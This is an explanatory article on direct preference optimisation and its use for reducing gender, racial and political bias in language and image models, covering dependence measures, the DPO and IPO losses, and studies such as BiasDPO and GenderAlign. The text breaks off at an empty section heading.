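# Direct preference optimisation for reducing bias in generative models

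## Bias as statistical dependence, and how DPO trains a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, on pairs of outputs in which a person or a program has picked the better one. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, while a parameter, β, limits how far the model may move from its starting version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to fit language models to human preferences, and tested it on film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue.

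Since 2024, other researchers have used DPO to reduce social bias. Some try to stop language models from repeating stereotypes, while others try to make image generators depict different groups of people more evenly or to remove the link between gender and income in synthetic data. They disagree about whether pairs of outputs are suitable training data for this, and much of the disagreement arises because "bias" can mean two different things.

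### Bias in one output and bias across many

A single output is sometimes enough to show bias. Allam (2024), whose *BiasDPO* project trained a small language model on biased and unbiased replies, gives a fill-in-the-blank example about a nurse who administered medication because "he" or "she" was the most qualified to do so. The biased reply fills in "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women. The unbiased reply is that the nurse's gender cannot be determined from the sentence. A single output is also enough in the examples from *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which separates stereotypes ("Girls are not good at math") from disparagement, meaning broad negative statements that discriminate against a group.

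The other kind of bias can't be seen in any single output. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) reports that of 100 images an image generator produced for the prompt "doctor", 6 showed women. For "engineer", none did. No single picture is objectionable, since plenty of doctors are men. One picture of a male doctor is also very weak evidence about the generator, because a generator that draws 94% men is only 1.9 times as likely to produce it as one that draws men and women equally often. A hundred pictures are much stronger evidence. A generator that draws men and women equally often would average 50 women per hundred pictures, with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 6 is almost nine standard deviations below the average.

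Text has this second kind of bias too. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to write profiles of individuals, and found that attributes such as political affiliation and religion were correlated with demographic group. A model could have this bias even if it passed every test for offensive sentences.

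Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, a difference between two single replies may be noise. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) therefore compares groups of replies. Its test uses three sets of ten replies to each question, two for one demographic group and one for another. A good bias measure should find a difference only between sets for different demographic groups. Measures based on sentiment failed to detect the differences between demographic groups.

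Software for measuring bias follows roughly the same division. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, has "lexicon" metrics, which detect hurtful words in the generated text, and "distribution" metrics, which count how often words associated with each group appear across a collection of outputs.

### Measuring dependence on a small table

Bias across many outputs calls for a measure, and the simplest place to see the usual ones is a table with four cells. Suppose a model writes rows of synthetic personal data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, work with generators of this sort, which are language models that write each row as text ("age is 20"). They call gender a protected attribute, one on which outcomes should not depend. Income is an advantaged feature, one whose link to gender would raise a fairness concern.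 Let the model produce the four possible combinations with these probabilities:

| | Low income | High income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Man | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If gender and income were independent, each cell would equal its row total times its column total, which is 0.25 everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual cell with that product, for one combination of a protected value $s$ and an advantaged value $d$:

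$$\text{PMI}(s,d) = \log \frac{p(s,d)}{p(s)\,p(d)}$$

For a man with a high income, or a woman with a low one, PMI is ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.470. For the two rarer combinations it is ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.916. PMI is positive when the model produces a combination more often than it would if gender and income were independent.

Mutual information (MI) is the average of PMI over the rows the model actually produces:

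$$I(s,d) = \sum_{s,d} p(s,d)\,\log \frac{p(s,d)}{p(s)\,p(d)}$$

Here, MI is 0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916), or about 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). PMI values can be negative, but MI cannot, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. If gender completely determined income in this table, MI would be ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Demographic parity is the condition that an outcome has the same distribution in every protected group. In the table, 80% of men and 20% of women have a high income, so the parity gap is 0.6. The ideal result is the same under both measures, since zero mutual information (MI) implies demographic parity, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out. However, the measures can give different figures for a partial reduction in bias. Halving the parity gap to 0.3, with the totals unchanged, reduces MI from 0.193 to about 0.046, a drop of 76%. For small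 gaps, MI shrinks with the square of the gap, so a reduction in bias will look larger when researchers report it as MI.

MI is better at handling several attributes at once. Suppose high incomes go only to women of one race and men of another, and all four groups are equally large. Income is then independent of gender alone and of race alone, so both pairwise checks return zero, even though gender and race together determine income exactly. MI between income and the pair of attributes is 0.693, which shows the dependence. If MI between the whole set of protected attributes and the whole set of advantaged features is zero, the data processing inequality guarantees that MI between any single protected attribute and any single advantaged feature is also zero.

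Equalised odds, the other common criterion, applies to a predictor, so it needs a third variable, predicted income, in addition to gender and true income. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of people with high incomes whom the predictor labels "high") and the same false positive rate (the share of people with low incomes whom it labels "high"). If the incomes in the table are true, a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for both men and women. It satisfies equalised odds but still has a parity gap of 0.6, because it reproduces the table. If the predictor instead has to label exactly half of each group "high", choosing people with truly high incomes first, it satisfies parity but not equalised odds. The true positive rate is then 1 for women and 0.625 for men, and the false positive rate is 0.375 for women and 0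 for men. When income depends on gender in the data, a reasonably accurate predictor cannot satisfy both criteria.

None of these measures shows whether the groups appear in equal numbers. A generator that made 90% of its people men, but gave men and women the same distribution of incomes, would have zero MI and perfect demographic parity. It would fail the condition in *Fairness Mediator* (2025), which requires a language model to assign every social group the same probability, given a concept such as violence. *FairLangProc* can compare each group's share with a uniform distribution, while Wang and colleagues use "deviation bias" to mean a departure from the shares in the real population. Anyone trying to remove bias across many outputs therefore has to choose first whether the target is independence, equal shares or real-world shares. For the image generator's doctors, the problem is one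 of shares while the prompt stays fixed, but it becomes one of dependence when doctors are compared with, say, nurses.

### From comparisons to a loss function

DPO starts from a theory of how people compare things. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the output that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every output a numerical score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in rewards:

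$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

This is a strong assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its conditions: preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures everything that matters about an output, only the difference in rewards counts, and judgements on different pairs are independent. People often violate these conditions in practice. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add that the model describes how probable a preference is but not how strong it is. A pair in which the loser is slightly clumsy and a pair in which the loser is toxic each count as one win in the data.

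DPO assumes that each output has its own reward, and this assumption needs care when the goal is to reduce bias. A person can score the nurse reply on its own, but it is much less obvious what score to give a single picture of a male doctor.

Before DPO, the standard way of using such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model $r$ to the comparisons. They then train the generative model $\pi$ to earn a high average reward without straying far from a frozen copy of where it started, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

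$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$, the distribution named first, and the order matters. The divergence from the gender and income table to the independent table, which has 0.25 in every cell, is 0.193. This equals the first table's MI, because MI is defined as the KL divergence from the actual table to the independent one. In the opposite order, the divergence is 0.223. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is only accurate on outputs like those it learned from, and because without a penalty the generative model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

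RLHF works but is cumbersome. Its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, has to generate new outputs throughout training. It also needs a "critic", a further model that predicts how much reward an unfinished output will eventually receive (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, using four steps of algebra.

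The first step is to solve the maximisation exactly. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model and reweighting each output by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted values over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, substituting this into the objective turns it into

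$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so we only need to minimise the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

Suitable rewards can make gender and income independent in the income table. In this example, the table is the reference model and its four combinations are the only possible outputs. The two rare combinations, high-income women and low-income men, get a reward of β ln 4, and the other two get zero. The exponential multiplies the rare cells by 4, from 0.1 to 0.4, and leaves the others at 0.4. Dividing by $Z$, which is 1.6, makes every cell 0.25, so gender and income are independent. Rewards on single outputs can therefore, in principle, remove a dependence that shows only across many outputs, provided someone knows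 which outputs to reward and by how much. If the reward for the rare combinations were above β ln 4, women would out-earn men in the resulting population.

In a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible text. The second step is to turn the formula around and solve for the reward. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the best model's probability for an output divided by the reference model's, the result is

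$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Read in this direction, the equation recovers a reward from a model. An output must have had a high reward if the trained model makes it more probable than the reference model did, and a low reward if the trained model makes it less probable. The first term on the right is the implicit reward.

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, and the third step removes it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction cancels it:

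$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model. Within each set of reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one can be written as an implicit reward. The proof requires that β is positive and that the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability.

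The last step is ordinary statistics. Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, which turns the ratio $\rho^*$ into $\rho_\theta$, and choose its parameters θ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

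with the average taken over the pairs in the data. Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each output under each of two models. The model does not have to generate anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The loss does not measure fairness or quality, so training pushes the model towards whatever the labels favour. Papers titled "debiased DPO" usually do not aim to reduce social bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) use a small number of human labels to correct systematic errors in preference labels from AI systems.

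### What training does to a pair

The gradient of the loss describes how a training step changes the model. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in the last bracket makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected output less likely. The σ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin in favour of the correct ranking grows, so pairs the model already ranks well have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

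In the nurse example, suppose the reference model gives the stereotyped reply a probability of 0.02 and the neutral reply 0.01, and that β = 0.1. When training begins, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Some steps later, the neutral reply's probability has doubled to 0.02 and the stereotyped reply's has halved to 0.01. The log-ratios are now 0.693 and −0.693, the gap between them is 1.386, and β times the gap is 0.139. Since σ(0.139) is 0.535, the loss falls to 0.626 and the weight to 0.465. If training had instead halved the neutral reply's probability and doubled the stereotyped reply's, the loss would have risen to 0.765 and the weight to 0.535.

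The starting loss was 0.693 even though the reference model was twice as likely to give the stereotyped reply as the neutral one. It would have been the same if the ratio had been a thousand to one, because the DPO loss depends on how much the relative probability of the two replies has changed since training began, not on which reply is more probable.

The loss also depends only on the gap. It would be the same 0.626 if the neutral reply had fallen to half its original probability and the stereotyped one to an eighth. The lost probability would then have gone to replies outside the pair, and the loss does not determine what those are like. The gradient does push up the probability of the preferred reply, but the two replies share the same parameters and often many of the same words, so pushing one down can also lower the other.

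With β at 0.1, quadrupling the relative odds of the neutral reply still leaves a loss of 0.626. Bringing the loss down to 0.1 would take a gap of about 22.5, which multiplies the relative odds by roughly six billion. That change would be enormous for a reply of one or two words, but it is less extreme for a long text, whose probability is a product over many words, so that small shifts on each word compound.

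DPO has to be adapted for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. A language model can compute the probability of a text exactly, word by word, but the probability of a finished picture is a sum over every path that could have led to it, which is impractical to compute. Li, Singh and Grover describe the usual adaptation, Diffusion-DPO, which works on single steps. It compares how accurately the trained model and the reference model predict the noise in the preferred picture and in the rejected one. The loss keeps the same structure but treats a more accurate prediction as a higher probability.

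### IPO, a variant with a target

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so training always favours a larger gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace a practical weakness to this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one output wins every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that result only with an infinite difference in rewards, which outweighs any finite penalty. The optimal model under DPO then gives the losing output zero probability, whatever the value of β. In a small dataset, even an output that would lose only 80% of the time can easily lose every comparison. Pairs written to contrast biased with unbiased text are an extreme case, because the unbiased text wins by design.

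Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It keeps the KL penalty but changes what the penalty is set against. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, and does without the Bradley-Terry assumption. For a single pair, with $\rho_\theta$ as before, the loss comes down to

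$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ where this formula has β. The gap in log-ratios is the same as in DPO, but IPO gives it a target of 1/(2β), and the loss is the same whether the gap is above or below the target by a given amount. With β = 0.1, the target is 5. The nurse pair, with its gap of 1.386, has an IPO loss of about 13.1. At a gap of 22.5, DPO would still widen the gap slightly, while IPO would narrow it.

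Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the first is always preferred to the second, and β is 1. DPO then drives the probability of the first output to 1, while IPO raises it only to 0.62.

Stopping early can leave a strong bias in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds a constant margin to the reference model's log-ratio for each pair, which may not be enough to reverse the order. With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, which changes the relative odds by a factor of about 148. If the reference model made a stereotyped reply 1,000 times as likely as the neutral one, a model with an IPO loss of exactly zero on that pair would still make it nearly seven times as likely.

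## The case for training on pairs of biased and unbiased text

The main argument for training on pairs is that they let developers train a model towards a quality that people can recognise but cannot define. For example, the question "How should a city reduce crime?" has no single correct answer, and nobody has a formula that scores every possible answer for bias. Comparing two answers is much easier. If one blames a racial group, most readers can say which is more biased.

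A well-made pair can also isolate the bias from the rest of the text. A language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each predicted from the words before it. DPO uses only the difference between the two texts' sums. With "Girls are good at maths" and "Girls are bad at maths", "Girls are" cancels exactly, "at maths" nearly cancels, and training acts almost entirely on the one word that differs. If the two texts had little in common, training would also reinforce any difference in length, tone or grammar.

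DPO also takes little compute because it needs no reward model or critic. The reference model should preserve most of the trained model's general ability.

### BiasDPO

Allam's *BiasDPO* is a simple test of these arguments. Its dataset has more than 1,100 prompts about gender, race, religion and their intersections, each with a biased and an unbiased completion. Allam wrote the first prompts and completions by hand, starting from topics that tend to draw out prejudice, such as gender roles. He then used GPT-4 to generate more, and reviewed and refined the results. One prompt is about the qualities of a moral person. The unbiased completion lists honesty, compassion and respect, while the biased one describes someone who follows Christian values and goes to church regularly.

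Allam used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released without RLHF, and trained it for five epochs with DPO and with three other losses. The first, IPO, sets a target for the gap between the two completions. The second, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), penalises the model until the unbiased completion is more probable than the biased one by a set margin. Unlike DPO's loss, this penalty depends on which completion is currently more probable. The third, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), doesn't need pairs, only a label marking each completion as desirable or undesirable.

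The main benchmark was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of its questions are ambiguous. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025), which also applies DPO to models that retrieve stereotyped documents, gives an example in which a man and a woman are late for a board meeting and the question is who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown". Other questions come with enough information to answer them, so a model that always answers "unknown" gets them wrong.

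IPO with β at 0.01 scored highest on BBQ, so the best-known BiasDPO results come from IPO rather than the DPO loss. Allam also ran this version on BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, which measure how toxic the model's writing is, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Better score | Phi-2 | Phi-2 after BiasDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, all | higher | 0.50 | 0.65 |
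| BBQ, gender | higher | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| BBQ, race | higher | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| BBQ, religion | higher | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| BOLD, all | lower | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| BOLD, gender | lower | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| BOLD, race | lower | 0.0144 | 0.0164 |
| BOLD, religion | lower | 0.0469 | 0.0613 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | lower | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | higher | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Allam writes that the trained model outperforms the original on all benchmarks. The overall scores support this, but toxicity on BOLD rose by 14% for race and by 31% for religion, two of the three subjects in the training data. The BOLD figures are tiny and have no error bars, so both these increases and the decrease for gender, from 0.031 to 0.030, may be noise.

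The gain on BBQ is large but probably slightly overstated, because Allam used BBQ to choose the best version. The drop of about a third in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts is more reliable evidence. BBQ covers nine kinds of bias, and the overall score rose at least as much as the scores for gender, race and religion, so Phi-2 probably improved on subjects that were not in the training data. It may have learned a general habit of replying that a question cannot be answered, as the unbiased completion does in the nurse example. The table doesn't separate ambiguous questions from the others, so we can't tell whether it did.

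### Pairs against simpler methods

Allam compared the trained model with the original and with other companies' models. These comparisons can't show whether the pairs mattered, because training on the unbiased completions alone might have worked just as well.

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared training on preferred responses alone with training on pairs. They trained six open models in two ways on StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate the preferred response to each prompt, while DPO used both the preferred and the rejected response. The researchers then asked the models BBQ's ambiguous questions and measured the percentage of responses that avoided the stereotyped answer. The last column gives the results for models without this training that were prompted to think step by step and avoid bias.

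| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 92.0 |

DPO beat SFT on five of the six models, so the rejected text seems to help. But DPO's average gain over the original model was only 3.2 points, and both Qwen models got worse. Prompting did far better. Xu and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on each model, and DPO beat one of the 24 combinations. On longer conversations, DPO improved all six models, by 0.8 to 8.8 points, and beat three of the 24 combinations.

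A study of political slant also found that prompting was about as good as DPO. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five models summarise transcripts of 100 videos from the US Congress. Some prompts contained loaded phrases, such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values", to push the summary to one side. A larger model scored the summaries for political neutrality from 1 to 5. The loaded prompts lowered the average score from 4.24 to 1.72. (The paper gives 2.14, but its five scores average 1.72.) DPO raised the average to 3.98, and an instruction to list the arguments for and against before summarising raised it to 4.16. DPO scored higher than the instruction on two of the five models. The paper does not describe how the preference pairs were built, so it is hard to connect the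 result to any particular kind of data.

These results weaken the argument for DPO based on its low resource needs. DPO does need little computing power for a training method. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on two consumer graphics cards. But prompting needs no training data. DPO's advantage over reinforcement learning has also narrowed, because newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also work without a critic.

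DPO looks better when compared with a full RLHF system. Xu and colleagues tested Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It lowered the BBQ scores of all four models, with Mistral-7B falling from 81.2 to 47.3. They suspect that the reward for helpfulness made the models too decisive, since the models answered "unknown" less often. However, Safe RLHF used different training data from DPO, so this was not an equal comparison of the two algorithms.

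There is good evidence that DPO preserves general ability, but less evidence that the reference model is the reason. In four of the models, DPO changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on BoolQ, a reading test, and by at most 2 points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues subtracted a "bias vector" from the model's weights, COPA accuracy fell by up to 34 points. But SFT, which has no reference model in its loss, changed accuracy as little as DPO did, so the small dataset may be why ability was preserved.

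The reference model also doesn't guarantee fluent text. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, froze the weights of a language model and trained only a short sequence of artificial tokens added before every prompt. In their toxicity experiment, DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent, even though the loss measured every change against the original model. They had to run SFT before DPO to get text that was both fluent and less toxic.

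### What a label records

The main argument for pairs was that people can tell which of two answers is less biased. Evaluators did at least agree with one another when Zhang and colleagues asked them to rank answers from three models by gender bias. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.731, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two further experiments it was 0.766 and 0.782. The evaluators had first passed a test on the study's guidelines, so untrained readers might agree less.

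The less biased of two answers can still be biased. Zhang and colleagues checked HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human preferences, and found 3,154 samples that were meant to reduce gender bias. In 293 of them, about 9%, the preferred answer was biased. A labeller who sees two biased answers can only pick the milder one, and DPO then makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Arif and colleagues guard against this with a filter that drops a pair unless the preferred answer is acceptable on its own. The filter is sensible, but it uses an absolute score, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

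Agreement among annotators does not prevent bias if they share a prejudice. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, signed each answer in an existing set of pairs with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, built to favour some of the names, then voted on the pairs. When two answers differed only in the name, names common among black Americans won about two votes in three. The reference model had signed with black-coded and white-coded names about equally often, but after DPO, a model with half a billion parameters put 99% of its probability on the black-coded names.

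DPO turned a two-to-one preference into a near-certainty because of how it uses β. A two-to-one win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.7. To get the optimal model, this difference is divided by β and the odds are multiplied by the exponential of the result. With β at 0.1, that multiplier is $e^7$, or about 1,100. The loss is the same whether the annotators preferred an answer for its content or for its signature.

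Real annotators have leanings too, though the evidence so far concerns style. In MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 people, longer answers tended to win, and DPO made the same small model's answers a third longer. Some of the added length may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public dataset with real, identifiable annotators that would allow the same test for gender or race.

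Their remedy is to add a parameter to the loss for each annotator's leaning towards a named attribute. The parameter accounts for part of the votes, so the model is less likely to absorb the leaning. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the signature experiment. But they also prove that prejudice and a real difference in quality would produce the same votes, so somebody has to decide how much of a shared leaning comes from each. By default, the trained model keeps the reference model's rate for the attribute, including any existing bias.

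### How researchers build their pairs

Few pairs in actual datasets match as closely as the two sentences about maths. A StereoSet example quoted by Xu and colleagues begins with a physicist getting ready for work. The preferred continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the rejected one describes an older white man with glasses. Because the two differ in age and eyesight as well as gender, and only one mentions race, a model could learn unintended lessons from the pair, such as that physicists don't wear glasses.

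GenderAlign is much bigger than BiasDPO, with 8,000 short dialogues, but its pairs are even less closely matched. Zhang and colleagues started from 3,843 sexist sentences in two existing datasets and 404 passages from five books about gender. GPT-3.5 turned these into questions and wrote an unbiased answer to each as the preferred one. The rejected answers came from Llama 2 7B, a weaker model trained to follow instructions but not to reflect human values. Three evaluators judged 99.7% of the preferred answers free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones biased. They also agreed that the preferred answers were better written.

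In about half of the pairs, the answers differed in quality rather than bias. Zhang and colleagues accept this and argue that a preference dataset only needs a clear difference between the two answers. That is enough for the loss to work, but a model trained on such pairs learns to write more like GPT-3.5, and being unbiased is only one part of that.

The trained models looked less biased. Evaluators ranked answers from three versions of Llama 2 7B, giving 3 points to the least biased and 1 to the most. The version trained on GenderAlign averaged 2.51, the version trained on 45,000 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF averaged 1.91, and the original averaged 1.58. The 13B models came out in the same order. The GenderAlign version also scored higher when both training sets had 1,000 pairs and the same mix of bias types, so neither size nor subject matter explains its lead. However, the test questions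 came from GenderAlign, which favours the model trained on it.

On BBQ, the 7B model's bias score for ambiguous questions fell from 2.2 to 0.3. This is weaker evidence of reduced bias than it seems, because the model answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A model that guesses has a bias score near zero whatever it has learned about gender. The 13B model answered 39.2% correctly, slightly better than chance, and its bias score fell less, from 2.5 to 1.7.

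Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, took more care over what the two texts have in common. They were competing in a Chinese contest in which a model has to rewrite a biased sentence without changing its meaning. Humans wrote the preferred rewrites, and GPT-4 was told to write rejected texts that fail in particular ways. Some rejected texts keep both the meaning and the bias, so that bias is the main difference within the pair. Others remove the bias but distort the meaning, which discourages the model from avoiding bias by changing the subject. The rest keep the bias and also distort the meaning.

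Their system won the contest with a BLEU score of 0.286, against 0.248 for SFT, 0.223 for a model trained with the BiasDPO setup and 0.218 for the same model without training. Cheng and colleagues blame BiasDPO's poor result on data that did not suit the task, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the choice of loss. But BLEU measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human rewrite, so a sentence that matched the human version everywhere except for one sexist word would still score well. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned to edit like a person, but weaker evidence that it removed bias.

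Arif and colleagues built their gender pairs without human labelling. They gave 1,000 prompts to an original model and to a version already made less biased with other researchers' methods, and collected five responses from each. They then used a formula to score every response for bias. Half of the score measures explicit bias, or whether the text contains gendered words such as "he" or "her". The other half measures implicit bias, or the imbalance between the probabilities the model gives to male and female words. They kept a pair only if the two scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained with SFT followed by DPO.

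| Model | Share of sentences with gendered words | Male-female imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 to 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.47 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.31 to 0.00 | 0.64 to 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.33 to 0.00 | 0.45 to 0.43 |

Gendered words almost disappeared, but the text became less predictable to a separate language model, which is a common sign of lower fluency. The published samples also contain some repetition. The trained Vicuna-7B continued a prompt about a friend who likes the colour grey and another about a friend who likes collecting with nearly the same sentences about someone "very social and outgoing".

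The imbalance fell much less, and for Vicuna-13B it hardly changed. Before training, that model's imbalance was 0.45, meaning that on average 72.5% of the probability for gendered words went to one gender. After training, that share was 71.5%. The less biased version that supplied the preferred responses had an imbalance of only 0.14. Other researchers had trained that version with a method that acted directly on its probabilities for male and female words, whereas DPO used only the text of its responses, which contained almost no gendered words.

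### Biases that no pair shows

The Vicuna result follows from the limits of preference pairs. A labeller or a formula can mark a reply with "he" as worse than a reply with "they", and training on such pairs teaches the model to avoid "he". To learn to balance "he" and "she", the model would need pairs that compare the two, but neither reply is better.

Pairs work well when one of the two texts is always worse. DPO then drives the probability of the worse text towards zero, which is the right target for an insult or a false claim about a group.

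Training a model to always prefer one text in a pair is the wrong target when the other text is harmless on its own. In StereoSet, a description of a physicist as a young woman is always preferred to a description of one as an older man. If DPO succeeded completely on this pair, the model would describe every physicist as a woman, replacing one stereotype with another. Xu and colleagues' score would not reveal this problem, because it counts an answer that reverses the stereotype as free of bias.

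Pairs could in principle still produce a balanced model, but the labels would have to be very precise. In the income table from the previous section, gender and income become independent if the rare combinations, high-income women and low-income men, receive an extra reward of β ln 4. With β at 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model converts that reward to a win rate of σ(0.139), or 53.5%, for a rare combination against a common one. At a win rate of 50%, the table doesn't change. At 60%, the rare combinations grow from 20% of the rows to 94%, and women out-earn men by more than men originally out-earned women. A labeller comparing two ordinary rows of data has no reason to prefer one of them exactly 53.5% of the time.

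Ferrara and colleagues' signature experiment shows the same sensitivity in a real model. Training on pairs greatly changed the share of names, but the annotators voted according to their own leanings, and nobody had chosen the resulting share.

GenderAlign's results fit this account too. On the WinoGender benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's probabilities for female pronouns correlate with the real share of women in each occupation. The average strength of the correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.372 for the 7B model and from 0.592 to 0.546 for the 13B model. Readers saw a clear improvement in individual answers, but the link between gender and occupation mostly remained.

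Political bias has the same two forms. A summary full of partisan phrases is visibly slanted, and Panchagnula and colleagues could have made pairs from such summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) measures the other form, which shows only across many summaries. In its test, a model summarises equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, and an unbiased model would produce about a third of each kind of summary. Small Qwen2.5 models produced between 44% and 54% left-leaning summaries. A left-leaning summary is not in itself a mistake, since about a third of the summaries should lean left.

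Avoiding gendered pronouns is often good enough in text, because "they" works in most sentences. But avoiding gender doesn't help a model that has to fill in the gender column in a table of synthetic people or draw a doctor.

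## Using statistical dependence itself as the preference signal

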